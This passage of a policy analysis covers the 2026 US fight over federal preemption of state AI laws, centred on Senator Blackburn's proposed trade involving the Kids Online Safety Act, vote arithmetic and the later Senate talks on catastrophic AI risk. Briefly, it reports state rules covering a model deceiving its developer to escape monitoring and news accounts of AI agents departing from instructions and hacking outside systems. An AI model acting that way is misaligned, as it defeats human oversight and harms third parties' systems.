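The Obernolte-Trahan draft would have displaced the law. A document from Trahan's office, quoted by Roll Call, said that the draft would "federalize" the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois. It listed two other California measures as preempted: AB 2013, which makes developers publish summaries of their training data, and part of SB 942, on marking AI-generated content. Roll Call noted that the bill makes no distinction between federalising a law and preempting it. The difference is that Congress would replace the frontier laws with similar federal duties, which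 state attorneys general could help to enforce, whereas a state law without a federal counterpart would stop applying for three years.

In September, a separate Senate draft also threatened to displace SB 53. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), the draft's negotiators, John Thune, Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar, wanted to override state AI laws and require AI developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. They had published no text either.

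### Colorado's AI law

Colorado has replaced its original law on algorithmic bias with a milder one, SB 189, which Bullock describes as more business-friendly. SB 189 would probably have survived a package limited to the subjects of KOSA, the NO FAKES Act and a federal age verification rule, since it deals with none of them.

Colorado's law would have been less secure if Blackburn had kept the political bias audits from her March draft. Together with Cook's formula, the audits would have let companies argue that bias in AI systems was now a federal subject and that Colorado could no longer legislate on it. Adding a federal protection to a package of this kind also expands the range of subjects on which states can no longer legislate.

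Bullock thinks the Obernolte-Trahan draft would "almost certainly" preempt SB 189. That may be too strong for the law as a whole. The draft exempts laws on the use of AI, so any duties on employers and lenders who use automated systems should stand, while duties on the companies that build those systems would be at risk of preemption. Future of Privacy Forum says many state laws bind both groups and do not clearly separate development from deployment. A court would have to decide which parts of such a law survive, and companies would not know which parts they had to obey until it did.

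### Would states lose stronger protections for weaker ones?

The main objection to all these plans is that Congress might replace good state laws with worse federal ones. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, told Roll Call that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts". Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who runs Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the Obernolte-Trahan draft turned the states' minimum protections into a federal maximum.

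New York and Illinois give frontier developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, while the federal draft would give them 15 days. The state definitions of such an incident, unlike the draft's, include cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring. According to Bullock, the draft would almost certainly override a Texas law that forbids developing AI systems with the intention of producing child sexual abuse material, even though the draft contains no child safety provisions.

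The federal draft is stronger on other points. It would make large developers hire licensed independent auditors every six months, and it would let the Commerce Department set minimum standards for their safety plans. California has no practical way to demand more from a company that publishes a thin plan, and Bullock cites xAI's as an example. He still considers the draft harmful on balance as written, mainly because it would block future state laws. He expects that as AI systems become more capable, states will adopt measures between 2027 and 2029 that were politically impossible in 2026.

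At least on children's safety, Blackburn's defenders had a better reply than Obernolte's. KOSA's duty of care would apply in every state, and most states have no such general duty. Families in those states would gain a protection and lose little. Bullock also argues that preemption should proceed issue by issue, and a narrow version of Cook's formula would roughly follow that approach.

The reply is a good argument for passing KOSA but a weak one for preempting state laws. The Senate bill already combines its duty of care with a floor, so Congress could apply that duty nationwide and let states keep stricter rules. A ceiling would not add any protection for children, though it would add uniformity, which is valuable to companies that operate in all 50 states.

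KOSA's duty of care is also limited because only the FTC could enforce it. A state that lets its attorney general or parents sue over harmful design offers a remedy that KOSA's duty does not, even if the state's duty is narrower. If the federal standard were a ceiling, families in that state would depend on the FTC to act.

The reply fails entirely for chatbots unless the package included the GUARD Act. Otherwise, a state would have lost its chatbot law in exchange for KOSA, which covers a different subject. In the spring, Daniel Cochrane of the Institute for Family Studies had predicted a similar exchange. He told The Daily Signal that House leaders would probably try to strip Blackburn's framework of its substance and keep broad preemption with minimal standards for children.

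By the end of June the House had passed a bill whose version of KOSA, according to Axios' *House vote sets up Senate clash over kids' online safety* (2026), had no duty of care but let states go further. Blackburn's package offered a stronger federal duty but might have barred states from exceeding it. States with strict laws of their own therefore had reason to prefer the House bill, though her package would have done more for states with none.

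## What leverage did Blackburn and the White House hold?

Blackburn could make it easier or much harder for the White House to find votes for preemption. President Trump could pressure the House Republicans who had blocked KOSA. Both sides had alternatives if the talks failed, and hers were probably better. But a deal also needed at least seven votes from Senate Democrats and their allies, which neither side could supply.

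### The votes a package needed

In August 2026 the Senate had 53 Republicans, 45 Democrats and two independents who sit with the Democrats, according to a surgeons' association directory, AAHKS's *119th Congress Leadership & Key Committee Reference* (2026). Cloture takes 60 votes, so the package would need seven votes from Democrats or independents, plus one for each Republican who refused to support it.

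Republicans can pass a budget bill on their own if they lose no more than three senators, PolitiFact noted. The table assumes that all 100 senators vote, and its last column also assumes that no Democrat or independent votes yes.

| Republicans voting no | Other votes needed to end debate | Result of a party-line budget vote |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | Passes 53–47 |
| 1 | 8 | Passes 52–48 |
| 3 | 10 | Passes 50–50 on the vice president's vote |
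| 4 | 11 | Fails 49–51 |

The four Republicans who had publicly opposed the 2025 moratorium alongside Blackburn could block a new party-line bill even if she supported it. Budget reconciliation was also poorly suited to the June package, because KOSA and the NO FAKES Act mostly regulate companies and have little direct effect on the budget. A bill with the provisions Blackburn wanted would almost certainly need 60 votes.

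With 60 votes needed, one Democrat could replace Blackburn. She mattered more for the senators she might bring with her. KOSA had 76 sponsors, including Blackburn. BillTrack50 lists 42 Republicans, 33 Democrats and one independent. If all 53 Republicans backed a package containing KOSA, it would reach 60 votes even if 27 of the 34 Democratic and independent sponsors rejected it over preemption. If Rand Paul and Mike Lee voted no, as they had on KOSA in 2024, it could lose no more than 25 of those sponsors.

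This plan would have collapsed without Blackburn's support, even though the vote count did not require her vote. A Democrat who had sponsored KOSA could easily justify voting against a package that the bill's own Republican author had rejected. But her support was not enough, because she could not make seven Democrats accept preemption.

The long list of sponsors also weakened the offer to Democrats. KOSA alone had 16 more sponsors than it needed to overcome a filibuster, and the Tech Oversight Project (2025), a group that campaigns against large technology companies, called the Senate version "filibuster-proof" in December. Democrats who wanted KOSA could vote for it without accepting preemption. Their best reason to accept both was that the House might otherwise block KOSA again.

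The Republican margin in the House was even thinner. The House Press Gallery's *Party Breakdown* listed 218 Republicans, 214 Democrats, one independent and two vacancies after a resignation in late April. If everyone voted and the independent sided with the Democrats, Republicans could lose only one of their own votes and still pass a bill alone.

### What Blackburn could offer

Blackburn had already helped stop preemption once. TIME (2025) wrote that the moratorium became "politically untenable" without her vote. The moratorium might have failed anyway, but White House officials had little reason to try again without her support. When the June talks became public, Axios described her support as key to passage and noted that the White House had not had it before.

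Blackburn could also vouch for a deal with groups that would otherwise have distrusted it. Child safety groups largely trusted her to negotiate a package that protected children, according to Mitchell's sources, but some would not endorse it until they saw the preemption language. Daniel Cochrane of the Institute for Family Studies also gave only conditional support. In April Blackburn's office quoted him calling her draft law "a great start", but in June he said his side would oppose any bill that preempted more than it protected.

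Bereaved parents were divided, so Blackburn could bring many of them to a deal but could not speak for all of them. Maurine Molak, a co-founder of the parents' group ParentsSOS whose son died after online harms, had endorsed the March draft even though it included some preemption. But The Tech Oversight Project complained in *Meta Wants to Co-Opt KOSA to Get Out of Court* (2026) that the White House was using "some version of KOSA as a bargaining chip" and that parents like Molak appeared to be shut out of the negotiations. Another mother who had lost a child told Mitchell that the exclusion was "devastating".

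The music industry was a safer source of support. The main trade groups for record companies, music publishers and songwriters had all endorsed her March draft. Several particularly praised its rule against training AI on copyrighted work without permission, which her office did not mention in June. Without that rule, they would still have had the NO FAKES Act to support, but they would probably have been less enthusiastic about the rest of the package.

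Blackburn's most useful ally on the right was Mike Davis, a conservative lawyer who runs the Article III Project, an advocacy group close to Trump. In 2025 he and Steve Bannon attacked the moratorium as a "clear giveaway to tech giants", as quoted in Axios' *What the AI pause collapse signals for tech policy* (2025). In 2026 Davis supported a federal override of state laws as long as it included protections for Blackburn's four Cs.

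Davis presented the four Cs as the president's own demand. In Article III Project's *A3P Statement on the Introduction of the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act*, he said Blackburn's bill delivered "exactly what President Trump directed". In the statement her office published in April, he also called for an end to the "50-state patchwork". Blackburn had turned Davis from a prominent opponent of preemption into a supporter, which nobody else negotiating with the White House had clearly done.

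It is less certain that Davis would also have supported the June package. He had singled out the audits for political bias and the requirement that AI companies get artists' consent before training on their work. Blackburn's spokesperson included neither in the June summary, and left out conservatives. Davis had insisted on all four Cs, so he could reasonably have objected to a deal that covered three.

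Blackburn could block a deal, but backing out of one with Ted Cruz in 2025 had made it harder for her to pass legislation. Joseph Hoefer, an AI lobbyist, told Axios that July that her withdrawal had "frozen whatever momentum was left" for KOSA and hurt trust in both chambers. Lobbyists for AI companies had reason to be annoyed with her, but Zweifel-Keegan, a more neutral observer, wrote a year later in *The plan to trade kids' safety rules for AI preemption* that relations between Blackburn and Cruz, and between Senate and House Republicans, were still frozen, though the White House might bring "a thaw".

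Blackburn's Senate seat gave her some protection because her term runs until 2031. If she lost the Tennessee governor's race, she would stay in the Senate for another four years, and the White House would still need her cooperation. If she won, she would leave in January 2027, so she could credibly threaten to obstruct preemption for years only if she lost.

### What the White House could offer

Blackburn already had the Senate votes for KOSA but still needed the House, where Speaker Mike Johnson had refused to bring the bill to the floor in 2024. Few people were better placed than Trump to change Johnson's mind. Before the current Congress began, PolitiFact called Trump his party's undisputed leader and expected his priorities to carry significant weight with House Republicans.

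There is little evidence that Trump pressed House leaders to include a duty of care in June. On 24 June Axios quoted Blackburn saying she was "grateful the White House has signaled its support for the duty of care", but no White House official confirmed this in the report. Five days after her statement, the House passed the KIDS Act without a duty of care. The White House may not have pressed House leaders to include one, or they may have ignored the pressure. Either way, Blackburn had not received the help that made the trade worth considering.

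White House factions also disagreed about how broadly a deal should preempt state AI laws, according to Axios. This made any promise less valuable to Blackburn, because officials who wanted narrow preemption could not be sure they spoke for those who wanted it to be broad.

Political pressure gave the White House reasons to keep talking. An unnamed conservative leader told Mitchell that the package was the administration's "last shot" at winning over part of the populist revolt against AI, and feared that Democrats would campaign in the midterms as the party protecting families from technology companies. The leader was sceptical of preemption and had an interest in making the danger sound urgent. Still, an administration worried about that attack would gain more from a child safety law than from another argument about state regulation.

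If the talks failed, the White House could keep using Trump's December 2025 order to sue states and threaten their federal funding. The Justice Department announced its AI Litigation Task Force in January. But *Executive Preemption and the Dormant Commerce Clause After Pataki and Paxton*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, describes the order as at odds with how legal doctrine has evolved. Lawsuits would also take time, and a ruling against one state's law would not necessarily invalidate another's.

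Even lawyers sympathetic to preemption preferred to achieve it through legislation. On 22 June the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a pro-business legal group, wrote that the administration appeared to be shifting its preemption strategy to Congress, "where it should be".

The administration could also pressure Republican legislators directly. MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026) lists this as one of the administration's three main tactics, alongside the order and attempts at federal preemption, and mentions Florida and Utah as targets. A frontier AI bill by Utah Republican Doug Fiefia died in the state senate after the administration sent a letter opposing it. Fiefia then unseated a state senator, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

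The letter stopped only one bill, and that bill's author still won a promotion. The tactic would be much less effective in California or New York, where Democrats write the laws and have little reason to fear a Republican White House. More states were regulating AI by mid-June, so the administration's position was weakening as it waited.

The White House could also look for another partner in Congress. In June, the obvious alternative was a draft by Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, but Zweifel-Keegan called the response to it "tepid". A more serious alternative appeared only in September, when Stan reported that Cruz, John Thune and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a draft.

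Blackburn had a better fallback than the White House in June. If she walked away, Tennessee's ELVIS Act and other state protections would stay in force, and the Senate could still take up KOSA on its own. Cruz's committee later approved it unanimously on 5 August, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Senate Commerce Advances Kids' Online Safety Bills* (2026). The White House would be left with lawsuits, funding threats and a growing number of state laws. But Blackburn might have only about six months left in the Senate, and KOSA still had no clear way through the House.

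### Trump's neutrality in the governor's primary

Blackburn also wanted Trump's endorsement in the Republican primary for governor of Tennessee on 6 August. She faced Representative John Rose and Monty Fritts, a state legislator, and all three presented themselves as strong conservatives. Rose and Fritts attacked Blackburn for saying she had voted to certify Joe Biden's 2020 victory, according to CBS News' *Sen. Marsha Blackburn wins Republican primary for Tennessee governor*. Trump's endorsement would have been the simplest answer to that attack.

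Trump had been reluctant to endorse a candidate for Tennessee governor since 2025, when he said he would "probably be forced" to but wished he didn't have to, according to John Rose's campaign's *Trump weighs in on primary race for Tennessee governor*. At a rally in January 2026, he praised Blackburn without endorsing her. He said he had "begged" her not to run because he did not want to lose her in the Senate, then said Tennessee was lucky to get her. Blackburn posted the clip and thanked him for "the support and kind words", according to the Chattanooga Times Free Press' *Trump* (2026).

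In early June, the Nashville Banner's *Trump says he won't endorse in Tennessee's governor's race* described a conversation on Air Force One during a trip to Memphis. Two members of Congress said Trump told lawmakers he would not endorse Blackburn because John Rose had been loyal, and quoted him as saying "John has been good to me." One of them understood this to mean that Trump would stay neutral, but added that "this president has been known to change his mind." A witness guessed that Blackburn's 2020 vote might also have played a part.

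Zweifel-Keegan wrote during the talks that Trump's endorsement would be "a boon" for Blackburn, as would a legislative victory, but he did not claim that anyone had offered the endorsement as part of a bargain. The reported timing also counts against the idea that Trump used it as a bargaining chip. NewsChannel 5's *What's the impact of Pres. Trump withholding his endorsement* places the Memphis trip in March, about three months before the package became public, and the lawmakers cited Rose's loyalty as the reason.

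The timing does not completely rule out a connection between the endorsement and the talks. Blackburn was already working with the White House on AI in March, and the president could still change his mind and reward her later. But he stayed neutral until the primary, and there is no direct evidence that either side raised the endorsement in the talks.

It was probably worth less to her in June than it would have been in late July. The Banner said she had consistently polled dozens of points ahead of Rose, but later polls showed a closer race. Rose put $13 million of his own money into his campaign, while Blackburn raised $10.8 million in total. In early counts, she won with about 44% of the vote, to 33% for Rose and 23% for Fritts (McCall, 2026, *Blackburn advances to general election, first woman to win party nomination*).

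Blackburn's supporters had also found a partial substitute for Trump's endorsement. A group affiliated with the conservative Club for Growth ran television advertisements for her that showed her with Trump. Her open cooperation with his White House on AI may have served the same purpose, and he could not easily end that cooperation without ending the talks.

### What neither side controlled

**The House leadership.** Brett Guthrie, the Republican who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, wanted both preemption and a children's safety law, but he had his own bill. Once he reached a compromise with Frank Pallone, the committee's senior Democrat, he no longer needed Blackburn's package to pass a children's safety bill. The House approved the KIDS Act by 267 votes to 117 (Mollenkamp, 2026, *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage*). That was 11 more votes than the bill needed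 under a fast procedure that requires two-thirds of those voting.

That vote made Trump's help less valuable to Blackburn. Before it, he could have asked House Republicans to act on children's safety. Afterwards, they could reply that they already had, and he would have to persuade them to reopen a compromise with Democrats to add the one provision they had deliberately left out.

KOSA was pending in the Senate Commerce Committee, which Cruz chairs. Republicans held 15 of its 28 seats, so a single defection could produce a tie on an otherwise party-line vote. That narrow margin was not a problem for KOSA, because 19 of the 28 members had sponsored it, according to Legisletter's *S. 1748*. Cruz had not sponsored it, and his power over the bill came from deciding when the committee would vote and what else it would consider.

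Blackburn depended on Cruz's timetable, and she had abandoned a deal with him the year before. Cruz had told parents at a rally on 12 May that the committee would advance KOSA, but The Washington Times (2026) reported that he gave no date. By late June he still had not scheduled a vote. He also had his own proposals, including a bill to keep children under 13 off social media and another on chatbots. According to Axios, Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, told reporters, "I don't think a Republican on the committee knows what he's going to propose."

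The trade put some pressure on Democrats. IAPP's *US Sen. Blackburn proposes AI framework to protect children, copyrights* predicted in the spring that including KOSA would test them, especially its co-author, Richard Blumenthal. They might have to explain why they had rejected a law they had wanted for years. Supporters of the package could also point to a poll for the American Principles Project, one of the groups the White House consulted, in which 83% of respondents favoured age checks in app stores.

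But the poll result was about age checks, and voters can support those without wanting Congress to override state AI laws to get them. Blumenthal and Cantwell didn't seem worried in late June. "Preemption should not be a part of it, period," Blumenthal said on a call about the House bill. He also wanted to stop the White House from "forming an alliance with big tech". Cantwell saw no need to tie children's safety to "bad AI policy".

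Blumenthal's refusal was especially damaging because Blackburn's value to the White House rested on KOSA's support in both parties. Democrats who had sponsored the bill would look to him for guidance as well as to her. The White House could do without his vote if seven other Democrats agreed, but those seven would have to vote against the position of their own party's lead author of the bill.

The talks became public on 8 June, about two months before Congress's August recess. In that time the negotiators had to finish the text, settle the disagreements inside the White House, find Democratic support, persuade the House and compete for time on the Senate floor. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader, supported action on AI but saw little room in the schedule. Zweifel-Keegan suspected that Schumer preferred to wait until after the midterms, when Democrats expected to be in a stronger position.

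Chuck Grassley and Dick Durbin, the leaders of the Judiciary Committee, were already trying to attach bills on explicit deepfakes and child sexual abuse material to the annual defence bill. Neither bill depended on preemption, so senators who wanted to do something for children before the election could support them without backing Blackburn's more difficult deal.

### Why Blackburn wanted a deal

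Blackburn said she wanted strong federal protections for children and a single national set of rules, and her earlier bills on privacy and children's safety support both claims. When she reintroduced KOSA in May 2025, she told the Senate that a generation of children had "become the product" on social media platforms, according to the Congressional Record.

Blackburn's conduct in June is better evidence of her motives than her speeches. With the primary six weeks away, the House was about to pass a bill that contained a version of KOSA. She could have welcomed it and claimed a victory, but *Kids online safety push clouded by House-Senate divide* (Mollenkamp, 2026) reported that she treated the duty of care as non-negotiable. *Data Privacy*, a page on her office's website, says she "will not greenlight a hollow House substitute". A senator who only wanted a law to show voters would probably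 have been more flexible.

Tennessee's interests explain part of what she asked for. Axios reported in 2025 that her main motives for killing the moratorium were the state's AI laws and KOSA. Her ties to the entertainment industry go back to at least 1995, when, according to McCall, she began two years as director of Tennessee's film, entertainment and music commission. But the music industry did not need her to accept preemption. The ELVIS Act was safe if Congress did nothing, and the NO FAKES Act was moving through its own committee. Home-state loyalty therefore explains her support for the NO FAKES Act better than it explains her willingness to trade on preemption.

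The case for an electoral motive comes mainly from commentators. In March, Axios described Blackburn as making her case to lead Trump's AI agenda in the Senate and mentioned her campaign for governor in the next sentence. PYMNTS, a business news site, wrote that she was "at pains to avoid openly clashing with the administration" even where her draft contradicted its policy. Her rivals were questioning her loyalty to Trump, which gave her a reason to be careful and to put his name in her bill's title.

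The campaign explains her tone more convincingly than it explains her policies. She first introduced KOSA more than three years before she entered the race. When she finally ran a campaign advertisement in June, during the talks, McCall reported that it showed her crushing fortune cookies in a restaurant to convey toughness on China. That choice of subject suggests she did not expect the AI deal to win her the primary. None of the commentators cites a statement in which she connected the deal to the primary.

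Axios also suggested that Blackburn was unlikely to give up the deal because she wanted to "cement her legacy in the Senate", but it did not attribute this to her or anyone close to her. Her public remarks offer some support for the idea. She told The Washington Times in January that 2026 would be the year "we get this across the finish line", in an interview that described the year as possibly her last in Congress.

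A wish for a legacy helps explain the timing, though it is hard to tell apart from conviction, because a senator who believed in KOSA and expected to leave soon would act in much the same way. If Blackburn had planned to stay in the Senate until her term ended in 2031, she could have held out for KOSA without preemption. If she expected to be governor by January 2027, then 2026 was her last chance to pass it herself, and the White House was offering help with the House that she had been unable to get elsewhere.

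## What happened to the package after June 2026?

The package stalled, and Blackburn appears never to have introduced it. From late June, Congress worked on children's online safety and state AI laws in separate bills, but none had become law by early December. Blackburn had by then won the Tennessee governor's race, so she would leave the Senate in January 2027.

| Date in 2026 | Step | How it treated the two halves of the trade |
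|---|---|---|
| 29 June | The House passes the KIDS Act | Children's safety, with no general override of state AI laws |
| 1 July | The FTC proposes a policy statement on state AI laws | Preemption only |
| 5 August | A Senate committee approves KOSA and other children's bills | Children's safety only |
| September | Senators negotiate a bill on catastrophic AI risks | Preemption, in exchange for federal rules on those risks |
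| November | Rep. Trahan proposes changes to a House bill on frontier AI | Preemption as a floor; states keep their protections for minors |
| Early December | Leaders finish the annual defence bill | The reported AI measures concern chip exports |

### Resistance in late June

Sources told Axios on 24 June that the negotiation was "proving difficult". Children's groups were uncomfortable with overriding state laws, White House officials disagreed about how many laws to override, and the House and Senate were far apart on KOSA.

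Solving one of these problems could make another worse. To reassure the children's groups, the negotiators might have had to exempt from preemption a state law that requires chatbots to give children hourly reminders. Officials who wanted broad preemption would then have gained little, because chatbot companies would still have faced different rules in different states. A compromise on preemption would not by itself have persuaded the House to accept KOSA's duty of care.

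The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, the think tank that wanted Congress to pass preemption by itself, objected to any trade. In its 10 June statement, *Congress Should Divide and Conquer on AI, Deepfakes, and Children’s Safety* (2026), Ash Johnson warned that pairing the issues "could sabotage the ongoing debate" on each. She thought Congress had made a mistake by removing the moratorium in 2025, and that preemption would correct it while leaving in place existing laws flexible enough to govern AI.

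Richard Blumenthal and Maria Cantwell, two of KOSA's leading Democratic supporters, also wanted to keep the issues separate, but they hoped to pass KOSA without the preemption ITIF wanted. A trade makes sense only if each side doubts it can win alone, and the Democrats had more reason than ITIF to think they could. The Senate had overwhelmingly passed KOSA in 2024 and, a year later, rejected a proposal to preempt state AI laws without setting federal rules.

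Blackburn replied publicly that the White House had signalled its support for the duty of care. This addressed the House's decision to leave the duty out of its new compromise, but not the worry about losing state laws. She still had not published the preemption language.

Chuck Grassley and Dick Durbin's amendments to the annual defence bill gave senators a way to act on children's safety without having to trade anything for it. Axios reported that the amendments included the DEFIANCE Act, on explicit deepfakes, and the STOP CSAM Act, which would let victims of child sexual abuse sue companies for hosting images of it. Senate leaders would still have had to choose the amendments for debate, and the Senate to adopt them.

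### The House passes the KIDS Act

Five days later the House approved its own children's safety bill, the KIDS Act, by 267 votes to 117. It began as a combination of 12 bills that included new parental controls for online games, messaging and AI chatbots. Brett Guthrie and Frank Pallone, the leaders of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, added privacy protections for minors and a federal registry of data brokers, the companies that trade in personal information.

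The House bill contains a version of KOSA that requires less of platforms than Blackburn's Senate bill. According to Mollenkamp, the House version would require platforms to have "reasonable policies, practices, and procedures" to address threats of violence, sexual exploitation, drugs, gambling and financial deception. The Senate bill also covers eating disorders, depression, anxiety and compulsive use.

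The difference would matter for a video app whose night-time alerts keep 15-year-olds checking their phones. The Senate bill would require the company to take reasonable steps to prevent compulsive use, such as turning off the alerts for teenagers. The House bill does not include compulsive use among the harms a company's policies must address. It would require the company to provide controls that limit features encouraging compulsive use, so a family could probably switch the alerts off, but only if they knew about the control and used it.

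Guthrie and Pallone strengthened the bill with some late changes. They removed a requirement that platforms' policies take technical feasibility into account, which companies could have used as an excuse. They also extended the required controls from features that "result in" compulsive use to those that "encourage" it, which should be easier to prove. But they dropped a requirement for verifiable parental consent and a clause stating that nothing in the bill required companies to weaken security tools such as encryption.

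Fifteen children's and medical groups wrote in support of the KIDS Act, so some children's advocates disagreed with Blackburn's view that a bill without a duty of care was worthless. Pallone told the House that the bill was "a floor, not the ceiling" and that states could still pass "stronger state laws, including those with a duty of care", Mollenkamp reported.

The Senate sponsors were not persuaded. Blumenthal had called the revised House bill "dead in the Senate" a week before the vote, according to MediaPost's *House Lawmakers Revise Kids Safety Bill* (2026). He and Cantwell asked the House to delay, and Cantwell complained that legislators hadn't had enough time to study the text. She said she hadn't understood it herself until she analysed it.

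Social media companies had recently lost lawsuits in New Mexico and California, and Cantwell's main objection was that the House version would let them get such cases thrown out. Mary Graw Leary, a law professor at the Catholic University of America, also expected the bill to shield companies from claims over products they knew to be harmful. Whether they were right would depend on how judges read the clause that spares stronger state laws. A judge who counted an ordinary negligence claim as a stronger state law would let the case continue, but companies would argue against that reading.

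House Republicans had weakened KOSA without satisfying critics who thought it threatened free speech. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression said the KIDS Act would give officials "unprecedented power to reshape the internet". Joe Mullin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation expected platforms to demand driving licences or face scans to find out which users were minors. NetChoice, the technology companies' trade association, preferred the House bill to the Senate's but still considered it unconstitutional.

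The KIDS Act would override weaker state laws on children's safety but not state AI laws in general, and this omission was its most important feature for Blackburn's trade. More than two-thirds of the members voting had supported the bill, which gave the White House almost nothing on AI preemption. Its supporters therefore had little reason to add preemption later, because doing so could have lost them Democratic votes they already had.

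### The Senate committee approves KOSA

Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, separated the two issues more deliberately. According to Stan, he cancelled a committee session on AI legislation planned for before the August recess, saying he wanted to focus on child safety. On 5 August the committee approved KOSA unanimously. Hagen (2026) noted in *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act* that the bill could now go to the full Senate, but senators would still have to settle their differences with the House.

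The committee advanced four children's bills in all, covering addictive design and AI chatbots, according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*. Several senators called the House package "toothless". Cantwell had worried in June that Cruz would bring the KIDS Act into the session, but the committee backed the Senate's version of KOSA.

The vote was a success for Blackburn as KOSA's sponsor, but it gave Democrats less reason to accept preemption in exchange for the bill. In June she could tell them that KOSA might not advance unless they accepted some preemption. By August they had voted for KOSA in committee without accepting any. The chatbot legislation had a similar effect because it gave children's groups another way to pursue rules that some of them had wanted in the White House package.

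The White House could still have helped win over House Republicans. But Blumenthal had already rejected preemption when KOSA was waiting for a committee vote, and he had less reason to accept it after the vote.

The full Senate did not vote on KOSA after the committee approved it. Shortly before the recess for the midterm elections, Blumenthal asked the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent, a shortcut that fails if any senator objects. Rand Paul, who had voted against KOSA in 2024, objected, according to Roll Call's *Houchin looks to push kids social media ban in lame duck* (2026). Blumenthal probably expected an objection, and may have wanted to show voters who was blocking the bill or to press Majority Leader John Thune to schedule a vote.

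Paul's objection did not mean that KOSA lacked support, but an ordinary vote would have taken several days of Senate time. Thune, who controls the schedule, may have seen little point in using those days on a bill the House was likely to reject, even though he sponsored KOSA himself.

House members were also still arguing about what they wanted. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, had proposed banning children under 16 from social media. In early September the Energy and Commerce Committee replaced her ban with a rule requiring platforms to get parents' consent before processing the data of users under 16. Later that month she introduced the ban again with Jake Auchincloss, a Massachusetts Democrat, and hoped to include it in a final package after the election.

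On 9 October Houchin told reporters that she knew of no negotiations on the subject during the recess. House committee staff had met their Senate counterparts on several issues, and she guessed that children's safety was "probably one of them". Members of both chambers still treated the duty of care as a red line. The two sides do not appear to have published an agreed text by early December.

### A different trade in September

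By September, Senate leaders were discussing a different measure to offer in exchange for preemption. Thune, Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, were negotiating a bill on the most advanced AI models, Rozen (2026) reported for Reuters in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*. Developers would have a duty of care to design their products to prevent "catastrophic risks". The government could block the release of a model it considered unsafe, and the developer could challenge that decision in federal court.

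In return, states could no longer enforce their own laws on certain risks from AI models. A Senate aide gave Rozen the example of using AI to design nuclear or biological weapons. So a state would probably lose a law that made developers plan against that danger, but keep a law requiring chatbots to remind children every hour that they are talking to a machine.

Like Blackburn's, this bargain would have the federal government impose a duty of care and the states give up some authority. But it left out children and musicians, and its preemption matched the subject of the new federal rules more closely than what the White House had reportedly proposed in June. Unlike the parts of Blackburn's package that her office had named, it also offered AI developers relief from state laws on catastrophic risk, such as California's SB 53.

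Rozen did not name Blackburn among the negotiators. The senators leading the talks were the majority leader, the committee chair whose 2025 compromise she had abandoned, and a Democrat. She may have contributed privately, but the Senate's most serious attempt to override state AI laws no longer depended on her.

The subject changed as alarm about AI grew. Rozen reported that the alarm came after AI agents had departed from human instructions and hacked outside systems, and after researchers leaving major AI companies had warned publicly. Members of both parties were asking for more oversight of advanced AI. In June, the White House had needed a popular cause to combine with preemption and had considered children's safety. By September, the danger from the models themselves had become another such cause.

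The negotiators still had to agree on who would test the models. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts, and Cantwell wanted scientists at the national laboratories to check whether a model could help with cyberattacks or weapons. Stan described control of the safety tests as the main dispute. Blackburn's March draft had also required federal testing of advanced AI, and the new talks still included a version of that idea after her package stalled.

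Congress also had little time. Rozen noted that the House planned to sit for only one week before the 3 November election, and the Senate for three. On 15 September, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) described Trump as still opposed to regulation. His opposition was a problem for Thune and Cruz, because Democrats would not support preemption without federal rules and Trump might not sign a bill with such rules. Blackburn had faced much the same problem with the provisions in her March draft.

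The talks soon stalled. Cruz and Klobuchar said the committee would not act before the election (Everett and Gold, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 29 September 2026). Cruz said "we don't yet have bipartisan agreement on that bill" and that the committee could now take it up only in the lame duck session, between the election and the new Congress. He also said he was frustrated.

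### Where the bills stood in early December

There is no public sign that Blackburn introduced the package or released its text. On 29 November, Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reviewed a year of federal attempts to override state AI laws without mentioning her package. It listed Trump's executive order, the White House framework and a proposed agency statement as the main attempts, and noted that none was a statute. The article previewed a conference panel, so the omission is not conclusive, but it would have been surprising to leave out a bill introduced with White House support.

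The agency statement came from the FTC, which voted 2 to 0 on 1 July to ask for public comment on it. Trump had ordered the FTC in December 2025 to explain when federal law overrides state rules on AI models' answers. Under the proposal, federal law would override a law like Colorado's AI Act to the extent that the state law conflicted with a federal regulatory scheme. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that the FTC had no authority to preempt state law. If a state refused to back down, the administration would probably have to persuade a court that the FTC was right.

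The administration had also challenged Colorado's original law in court, as had Elon Musk's company xAI. The state replaced the law with a milder one in May, before any judge had ruled. That suggests lawsuits could help the White House even if it didn't win them, although Colorado's legislators may have had their own reasons for the change. The White House therefore had some ways to weaken state laws while Blackburn's talks made no progress, but it had no general power to override them.

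Meanwhile, the leading House bill on preemption had become more favorable to the states. Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, who had published a draft with a three-year ceiling in June, now had a bill called the FRONTIER Act. It would stop states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. States could still apply general laws, regulate companies that use AI and protect minors.

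On 19 November, Trahan proposed going further by turning the preemption into a floor, so that a state could, for example, set a shorter deadline for reporting dangerous incidents. Broadband Breakfast noted that the question would pass to a Democratic House in January. Companies that wanted a single national rule would get much less from a floor, since they would still have to follow the strictest state's rules.

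In June, the White House wanted to override state rules on social media and chatbots for minors, according to unnamed sources. The FRONTIER Act would instead leave state protections for minors in place, so its sponsors had no need to offer KOSA in exchange for overriding them.

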